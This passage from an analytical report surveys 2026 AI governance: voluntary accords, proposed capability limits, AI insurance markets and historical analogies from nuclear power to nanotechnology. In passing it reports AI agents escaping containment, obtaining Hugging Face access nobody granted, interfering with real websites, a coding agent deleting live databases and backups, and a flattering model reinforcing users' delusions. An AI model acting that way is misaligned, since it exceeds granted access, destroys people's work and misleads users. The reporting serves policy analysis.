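Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show how often such habits lead to disaster, because they chose cases that ended in one. Their evidence about AI companies also comes mostly from public documents and statements by people who resigned. The companies' response in 2026 doesn't entirely fit the pattern, because an organisation that had come to accept these escapes would be unlikely to have cut off internet access. OpenAI also suspended the training and testing of its most capable models in September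 to work on safety. But both companies acted only after their systems had affected outsiders, and the police tip went unreported for two months.

Mengesha identifies a different gap. The frameworks set out when a company should hold back a model, but not how it should work with others if something goes wrong anyway. For example, no framework makes clear whether the developer, the cloud provider or the government should act first if a model copies itself onto outside computers but can't improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public register in which developers, cloud providers and governments would file their plans in advance, so that an official could find conflicts and omissions. Nuclear regulators already share a standard scale for classifying incidents. A register would not have helped organisations that never noticed a break-in, but a developer that found one could have used it to see whom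 to call.

### An accord and a call without penalties

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down while safety research caught up. He wanted independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among democratic countries, and eventually some agreement with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump refused to slow down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as a way to hold China back.

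Trump and six company leaders instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The companies do not have to publish the audit results. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other.

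According to AI Central, the accord is 308 words long, sets no deadlines and names no auditors. AI Central also argues that every signatory already had the kind of controls it calls for. If so, the accord added little, but it may matter more later because the signatories accepted that its measures might one day become law.

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Like the voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials, the Call does not penalise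 companies that stay out or do nothing.

### Proposals to limit how capable AI becomes

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to AI's abilities and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he considers this urgent because he expects AI to contribute to fundamental advances in AI training as soon as 2027, and progress could then move faster than safety work.

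His main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity, or "pretraining loss", is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of company code kept out of their training, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as someone choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model scoring 0.76 was as uncertain as someone choosing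 among about 2.1.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even an AI with good values could escape control if it became too intelligent for people to follow. Their proposed limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

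In a second essay published the same day, Amodei proposed settling such questions by law. Government agencies or licensed testers would be able to block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

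Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date. Anthropic had also disclosed much the same delay to investors in October, before it listed its shares. But the blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own pretraining losses and explained why he thought they would make a poor limit by themselves. Developers improve a model after pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. This can make the model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's index of general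 ability, on which higher is better:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese news report, from 凤凰网, explains that developers could also cheat by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss figure but not the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

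Kaplan works for a competitor, but Mowshowitz had already made the first objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz added that companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A model that uses longer tokens has more text to predict at each step, so it can score worse without being less capable. Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too, so Kaplan's reply mostly strengthens the plan. Kaplan would also track a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

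A private agreement could also break competition law, which generally treats agreements between rivals to hold back their products as suspect. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to stay within the law. A statute like the one Amodei wants would largely avoid this problem. Mowshowitz thinks neither company's safeguards are close to sufficient, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts Amodei's belief that careful management can make the risks very small.

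### How much AI research is about safety

Safety is still a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with it, although the annual number roughly quadrupled. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and related work. Both counts predate the incidents of 2026, and the staff Anthropic is moving would noticeably increase McAleese's total.

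Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, so the true figures could be quite different.

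For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument about why a machine would gather resources and resist being switched off. Many of the experts therefore saw the warning as a legitimate topic without knowing one of its main arguments.

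The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus sets out what specialists want to study. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Bengio and colleagues give priority to three problems. The first is misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. The second is the safety of models that anyone can download and modify, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Third, they want better tests for systems that recognise when someone is testing them, and ways to check the AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI.

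### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru replied to the pause letter within days, together with three of her co-authors on the language-model paper that Google had wanted withdrawn. They argued that the letter drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media, and toward imaginary machine minds.

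In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

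These results are good evidence against the idea that one worry drives out another in readers' minds. Critics can answer that they meant institutions, which have limited money and time. A minister who spends a year on a bill about extinction can't spend that year on biased software, however worried voters are about both. Some evidence supports the critics. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which leaves out most discrimination. Araujo and colleagues report complaints that the safety institutes might neglect fairness and bias. But the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of harm, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes child safety and users' mental health.

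Critics also argue that the warning helps the companies that repeat it. Talk of enormous danger makes a product sound powerful, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors. AI Central calls the companies' safety campaign regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. It reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, sees the campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

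The state laws are weak evidence for this, because they exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the main duties, and Amodei wants a federal law to exempt smaller companies too. The companies have also asked for rules that could stop their own products. However, they risk little by asking for a law that the president opposes, and the accord they signed required much less. Their motives are probably mixed, as Swiss Re's were when it warned about nanoparticles.

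### The case against catastrophic risk

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give one of the fullest sceptical arguments in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of AI by limiting what it may do, since an intelligent system has only as much power as people give it. They also object to estimates of the chance of extinction because there are no past cases or accepted theory on which to base them. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, they argue, would concentrate power and leave society less able to cope when something failed.

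The incidents of 2026 partly support them. The known damage was limited, and ordinary precautions could have prevented much of it. But OpenAI's agents obtained access to Hugging Face without anyone at the company deciding to give it to them, which weakens the argument that people will stay in control by choosing what to hand over.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and misuse as well as trying to prevent them. People who take catastrophic risk seriously have moved towards the same position. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area of research because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They proposed measures such as repairing software flaws faster, sharing reports of serious incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would be useful whether or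 not an AI system ever escaped human control.

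## AI and insurers, 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI risk that insurers carried in 2026 was under policies that neither included nor excluded AI, which is known as silent cover. The broker Aon put the share at more than 90 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers had also covered nanotechnology unintentionally, but they were already receiving AI claims. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024.

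Silent cover leaves insurers and customers unsure who will pay. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. The newest surviving copy was three months old. Cyber insurance policies usually assume that an intruder has broken in (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). This agent used valid credentials, so a typical policy might not have paid.

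### One fault, thousands of claims

A fault in an AI model can harm the customers of every business that uses it, whereas an employee who gives bad advice usually harms one customer at a time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, supply more than 80 per cent of the business market for models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made a change to GPT-4o that left the model so flattering that it sometimes reinforced users' delusions. The company reversed the change a week later.

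Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. The comparison depends on the size of the claims, since 10,000 claims averaging $40,000 would also total $400 million, while the same number averaging $1 million would total $10 billion.

Linked claims are also harder to prepare for, even when the average loss is the same. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of making a $1 million claim in any year:

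| | Each business has its own faults | All the businesses share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Ordinary year | About 100 claims, or $100 million | No claims |
| Very bad year | About 130 claims, or $130 million | 10,000 claims, or $10 billion |
| How often a year is at least that bad | About once in 500 years | Once in 100 years |

A premium of $10,000 per business would cover the average loss in both cases. The insurer would need only a modest reserve for bad years if the faults were separate, but it would need a century of premiums to pay for one bad year if the fault were shared. Even if it capped each claim at $500,000, it would owe $5 billion for a shared fault.

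Real AI losses fall between these extremes. Many businesses keep a second developer's model as a backup, and several insurers would share the claims, although some of the cost could reach the same reinsurers. Trout and colleagues think the risk of linked losses is low or manageable for now, but they expect it to grow quickly. Linked losses could also come from causes other than a model fault, such as a court ruling that makes thousands of businesses liable at once. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause linked losses.

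### Exclusions on offer and exclusions in use

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business liability policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* says the insurers feared billions of dollars in claims from chatbots and AI agents.

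WR Berkley proposed the broadest wording, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Ordinary office software now contains AI, so an insurer might use this wording to contest a claim in which AI played only a small part. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own exclusion immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

Insurers no longer need to write their own exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American business insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional forms that exclude harm arising from generative AI, as the National Law Review sets out:

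| Form | Policy it changes | What it removes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

A business whose policy includes CG 40 48 would be covered if a chatbot's instructions led someone to flood a kitchen, but not if the chatbot defamed a competitor. CG 40 47 would exclude both. The National Law Review warns that the phrase "arising out of" can apply even when AI was only one of several causes.

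An insurer can have the option of using a form without including it in any policy. AIG and Chubb both have that option with the new forms, but AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically. Regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the exclusions insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval only permits insurers to use them. No source cited here gives the number of policies that contain an exclusion. Aon's 90 per cent figure can't be used to work it out, because it describes only the AI risk that insurers still cover.

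Brokers expect the exclusions to spread. In October 2026 Nick Studer of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh said it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excluded AI. The nanotube exclusion of 2008 never became common, but it came from a single insurer acting alone. Any American insurer can now add ready-made wording to exclude AI when a policy comes up for renewal.

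### Insurers that chose to cover AI

Several cyber insurers instead wrote AI coverage into their policies. Axa XL did so in October 2024, and Coalition followed in 2025. Typical wording confirms that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure, and that fraud cover applies when criminals use deepfakes. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to such a fraud in 2024, after staff joined a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues.

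This cover is often small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports efforts to cap AI losses in cyber policies.

Munich Re, whose 2002 report on nanotechnology drew little response, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. If a model performs worse than its seller guaranteed, for example because conditions have changed since its training, the policy can cover what the seller owes its customers. Coverage limits go up to $50 million, an eighth of what Kalinich thought insurers could absorb in a single loss.

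*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For 461 combinations, insurers' public materials stated or implied a position. Insurers offered cover in about 53 per cent of these, left the matter unclear in 28 per cent and excluded the threat in 20 per cent. Much of the evidence came from marketing, so the true share of cover is probably lower. No product covered the failure of one model across many customers.

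### Testing before cover

Some specialist insurers test an AI system before insuring it. Armilla does this and may refuse to cover medical diagnosis or mental health uses, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Armilla also requires continuing checks on the model's quality.

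Trout and colleagues explain how tests can partly replace a record of past losses. Testers give the system realistic tasks to see how often it fails, then attack it to see how much damage a failure could do. Suppose a customer-service agent gives 5 costly wrong answers in 10,000 simulated conversations. If it handles a million real conversations a year and each wrong answer costs $300, the expected loss is $150,000. A filter that halved the error rate would save the insurer $75,000 a year, and the insurer could offer part of that as a discount.

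This method works poorly for rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in that test.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, links insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. To get its AI agents certified, a business must install specific safeguards and pass tests by outsiders every quarter. To reduce false answers, for example, the standard calls for filters that compare the agent's answers with its sources, and for citations that users can check. The company also revises the standard every quarter, because one revised every five years would soon be out of date.

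*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which the company published in July 2026, argues for building a whole market this way. According to the paper, large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents, agreed on definitions and tested systems regularly. Its many co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and several insurers, though they don't all endorse every claim.

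### The case for insurers as private regulators

An insurer that approves a careless customer may have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary auditor mostly risks its reputation. Insurers can also act faster than a legislature because they can change their terms at each renewal. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) suggests that AI could become safer even if insurers withdrew coverage, since businesses would then have to bear the losses themselves.

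Trout and colleagues offer several precedents. In 1894 American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards, and officials later wrote many of its standards into building codes. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists set up a project that pooled claims to find out what was killing patients. The findings led to new practices, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better drugs and equipment may also have helped.

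Insurers have also sometimes judged a new risk well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years.

### How far the pressure reaches into AI research

Most of this pressure falls on businesses that use AI, not on the laboratories that develop it. AIUC-1 contains no requirements for the developer of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by faults in that model, at least for now, because those losses are the most likely to hit many policyholders at once. An insurer that follows this advice has little financial reason to ask how the developer trained or tested the model.

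Customers could still pass the pressure on to AI developers. A bank that needs a certificate for its AI agent may prefer a model that resists attacks, and developers want the bank's business. Insurers also sell the largest AI developers some special policies, which serve partly to reassure investors and regulators. Before issuing these policies, insurers often run simulations, which the Hindustan Times article describes as a "de facto audit" of the technology.

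Insurers may struggle to examine the most advanced AI systems. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asked how insurers could price a risk they could not independently test, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Insurers also often know little about how their ordinary customers use AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they can't see which models a business runs or whether it has the safeguards it describes.

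None of the sources cited here names a developer that changed a model or a safety test because an insurer asked. Trout and colleagues, who had good reason to publicise such a case, rely on examples from other industries. The changes developers are known to have made had other causes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had interfered with real websites. Private negotiations could have had undisclosed effects. On the public evidence, though, insurers have set written rules that some businesses using AI must follow to keep their cover, but have not changed practice in AI research.

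### Doubts about insurers as regulators

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells both the insurance and the certificate it recommends. Some people in the industry consider its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The report acknowledges the conflict of interest where it compares AIUC-1 with other standards.

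One headline figure deserves particular caution: the company's estimate that about $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. The company took an International Monetary Fund forecast and adjusted the country's AI readiness score, lowering it by 0.06 for a bad outcome and raising it by 0.02 for a good one. The $200 billion is the difference between the two results. The company chose the size of both adjustments, so the figure reflects its assumption about how much insurance matters and is not evidence for that assumption.

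Insurers can also make money without making anyone safer, by raising prices, lowering coverage limits or turning risky customers away. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, and most scholars doubt that it has done much to improve security. Trout and colleagues disagree, citing a survey of German businesses in which losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured businesses but by 250 per cent across the economy. However, careful businesses may have been more likely to buy insurance, or insurers more willing to accept them.

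Competition for customers also weakens insurers' demands, as it did with nanomaterials. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that some insurers have helped customers hide information that could have been used against them in a lawsuit.

A similar problem could affect the White House accord of September 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce the accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability. Executives would then have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage written reports of it.

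The largest developers can operate without insurance. They have enough money to pay many claims themselves, and specialist insurers think the developers' liabilities could reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would cover 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion loss. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". They have continued to build and release models without it, so an insurer can't stop them by refusing to cover them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI, which would make a refusal a stronger constraint.

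### What a government backstop would change

By October 2026 some people in the industry were calling for the US government to pay for AI losses too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues had included such a backstop in their plans for catastrophes, with the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power as a precedent. They also proposed that the leading AI developers insure one another, so that each would have a financial reason to check the others' safety.

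A government backstop could weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance would save $10 million a year, so it would be worth buying. If the government paid for everything above $1 billion, the developer and its insurers would face an expected loss of only $1 million a year. The safeguard would save them $500,000 a year, so they would have no financial reason to buy it.

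This example assumes that the developer would otherwise pay in full. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the public already bears part of the risk of a very large disaster. Still, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry make a similar argument against shielding developers from liability. They argue that developers manage risks carefully because they might have to pay.

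The effect on insurers would depend on the backstop's conditions. If the government offered it free to every developer, they would have less need for private cover and less reason to accept an insurer's demands. If the government required developers to buy as much private insurance as they could get and to pass independent tests, a developer that an insurer refused to cover could lose its government protection as well. Insurers would then have more power over the largest developers than they have now, though they would still have little money at stake in the worst disasters. The government would therefore need to set some of the safety requirements itself, or charge developers a fee that fell as their safeguards improved.

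## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

People who propose rules for AI often borrow them from an older technology. Supporters of a government backstop, for example, borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear power. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* identifies five stages at which such comparisons have influence, starting with innovation itself. Other writers compare AI to nanotechnology, genetic engineering or the internet, and reach different conclusions partly because they start from a different technology.

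### Did nanotechnology get it right?

Andrew Maynard, who led nanotechnology safety research for the US government, thinks AI developers should learn from his old field. He and Sean Dudley argued this in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2023 and summarised their argument for The Conversation. They say the conflict over GM crops made people in nanotechnology worry about a similar backlash. Scientists, companies, campaigners and officials then worked together on safety standards and research plans, and Maynard and Dudley believe this allowed the technology to thrive. They found AI "much more exclusionary" in 2023, when the White House mostly consulted company heads and the Senate mostly heard technical experts. The White House accord of September 2026, between the president and six companies, was exclusionary in the same way.

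Their evidence is largely Maynard's own experience, and he had earlier judged nanotechnology more harshly. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen, Maynard and colleagues called the global response to warning signs about nanomaterials "patchy at best" and wrote that governments had been slow, and sometimes complacent, about collecting basic data. They added that the response to earlier technologies had been worse, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, but doing better than the asbestos industry is a low standard. It is also unclear whether wide participation made nanotechnology thrive. Citizens' juries and focus groups rarely changed a decision, and companies would probably have sold useful materials without them.

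A Greenpeace campaigner quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017) thought campaigners had probably lost ten years by worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts of it were dangerous. "AI" is at least as broad a label, since it covers both spam filters and agents that break into computers.

*Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) examines 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. The documents often included warnings that laws might stifle innovation, but hardly ever included the same warning about ethics codes. The paper draws six lessons from research on other technologies. Governments should share decisions with companies and civil society, do more than correct market failures, and pursue social goals as well as growth. Countries should cooperate on research. AI ethics should build on decades of work on the ethics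 of computing, and developers should adopt responsible innovation.

Many AI ethics codes take their principles from medicine, where people generally agree that the research is worth doing and ethics mainly has to protect patients. Nobody can assume that a new AI system is worth having, so the first question is whether to build it, and a code modelled on medicine may leave that question out.

Most of the scholarship behind the six lessons recommends practices without showing that they changed what laboratories did. Responsible innovation, for example, remained marginal in most areas of the EU's own research programme. Ulnicane and colleagues also concede that well-organised businesses can take over forums meant for the public.

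### What happens when promises reach a regulator

Klaessig (2021), in *Traversing Technology Trajectories*, describes how promises made to win funding for a new technology later affect regulators, who usually had no part in making them. American officials promoted nanotechnology by promising "unique" phenomena. This made reviews harder for the Environmental Protection Agency, which had 90 days to review a new chemical and usually filled gaps in the data with results from similar ones. If a material's behaviour really was unique, the agency couldn't know whether any similar chemical existed. It ended up treating each company's carbon nanotubes as a separate substance and limiting people's exposure to them.

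The Food and Drug Administration had less difficulty, although it received 359 submissions for drugs containing nanomaterials between 1970 and 2015. Drug companies always make bold claims, and the agency requires them to prove these in stages. In biotechnology, regulators had often studied the same biology as the researchers, which made them receptive to new products, perhaps too receptive.

Klaessig expects AI to resemble nanotechnology in the breadth of its promises and biotechnology in having many separate inventors. AI differs from both because nobody knew in 2021 who would regulate it. Klaessig's main example is the driverless car, where the owner, the manufacturer, the software company or the repair garage might be liable after a crash.

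A car has one purpose and a long history of safety rules, so we can learn little about general-purpose models from that example. The EU and three American states have since passed laws aimed at AI developers. Klaessig is inconsistent about whether biotechnology offers any guidance on judging AI as a process. He discloses that he represented a chemicals company in some of the nanotechnology discussions he describes. Even so, the contrast between the two agencies is useful. Dario Amodei's proposal for licensed testers who could block a dangerous model would give AI something like the staged trials for drugs.

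### Can anyone control the ingredients?

The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One of Vermeer's main concerns is whether there is something physical that officials can control. Inspectors can track uranium, but encryption is mostly mathematics and software, and determined users obtained it even though the United States restricted its export as a munition. The restrictions also led designers to allow deliberately weak encryption in technical standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting flaws in 2023.

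Vermeer's advice depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs scarce and expensive equipment, something like nuclear inspection could work. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. If dangerous AI is cheap to build, shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, may work better than strict controls. Vermeer adds that a halt is unlikely to succeed unless people agree on the danger, and notes that even many signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it.

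By 2026, AI fitted both the first and third descriptions. The most capable models need enormous computing power, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind. A dangerous ability could therefore begin under the control of a few companies and spread widely within a year. Vermeer's favourable view of genetic engineering depends on leaving biological weapons out of the comparison.

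Critics of the nuclear comparison say that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that officials can still learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI. One cautionary example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, much as a Chinese state newspaper dismissed Amodei's call to slow AI down. But Hatz's defence makes a comparison almost impossible to refute, because officials can copy the old policy if the two technologies are alike and learn from the differences if they are not.

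### Asilomar as a test case

MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, wanted to know whether biologists had really averted a danger at Asilomar in 1975 (MIRI, *New Report*, 2015). In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined six features that can make AI safety work look unpromising. The danger is new, few eminent scientists are worried, and the reasoning is complicated. The precautions may be useless if the danger isn't real, there is little feedback on whether they work, and the danger is at least 15 years away.

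Asilomar shared four of these features to some extent. It differed in that leading biologists ran the meeting and dealt with experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled spending little time on dangers more than five years away.

Grace was unsure whether the precautions would have worked against a severe danger. Suppose a harmful organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. If the organism gives people a stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month. An AI safeguard that usually works would have the same weakness against a catastrophe that needs to happen only once.

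The biologists also acted because they feared the consequences for themselves. On the last evening of their meeting, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists whose work hurt someone, and the alarmed participants agreed on recommendations the next day. Grace also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but accepted that other people's might not be.

Part of the comparison is now out of date. In 2015 AI researchers rarely led efforts to deal with AI's dangers, but by 2023 the heads of leading companies had signed a statement about extinction, and by 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist considered the matter urgent. These changes make AI more like the DNA case, though it has become less like it in other respects. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that biologists found agreement easier because their field was small and commercial pressure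 was weaker.

### Ten warnings side by side

The table gives the furthest stage of uptake supported by reasonable evidence. "Who paid" refers to research on the technology itself. Hansen and colleagues report about 2,000 specialised nanotechnology companies and an estimate that governments invested $8.4 billion in research and development in 2008 and companies invested $8.6 billion.

| Warning | Who warned | Measurable at the time? | Who paid | Who had to comply | Cost of complying | Furthest stage |
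|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos dust | Inspectors, doctors, life insurers | Yes, but decades late | Companies and government | Many factories, later builders | Dust control, then the product itself | Changed practice, slowly |
| Reactor accidents | Government experts, then insurers | No, only estimated | Mostly government | A few utilities and manufacturers | Containment buildings and insurance | Changed practice |
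| Recombinant DNA | The researchers | No | Mostly the NIH | A small field at first | A seven-month pause, then safer laboratories | Changed practice |
| GM crops | Campaign groups and shoppers | In part | Companies and governments | A few large companies | Much of the European market | Changed practice |
| Self-copying machines | Drexler, Joy, ETC Group | No | Mostly governments | Anyone pursuing such machines | Whole lines of research | Legitimate topic, later lost |
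| Nanoparticles | Toxicologists, campaign groups, Swiss Re | Yes, in animals | Governments and companies | About 2,000 companies, plus laboratories | Reports and some tests | Rule with a penalty |
| Solar geoengineering | Campaign groups, Saami Council | Only for small tests | A public funder, private donors | One team at a time | An outdoor test | Rule with a penalty, and two halted tests |
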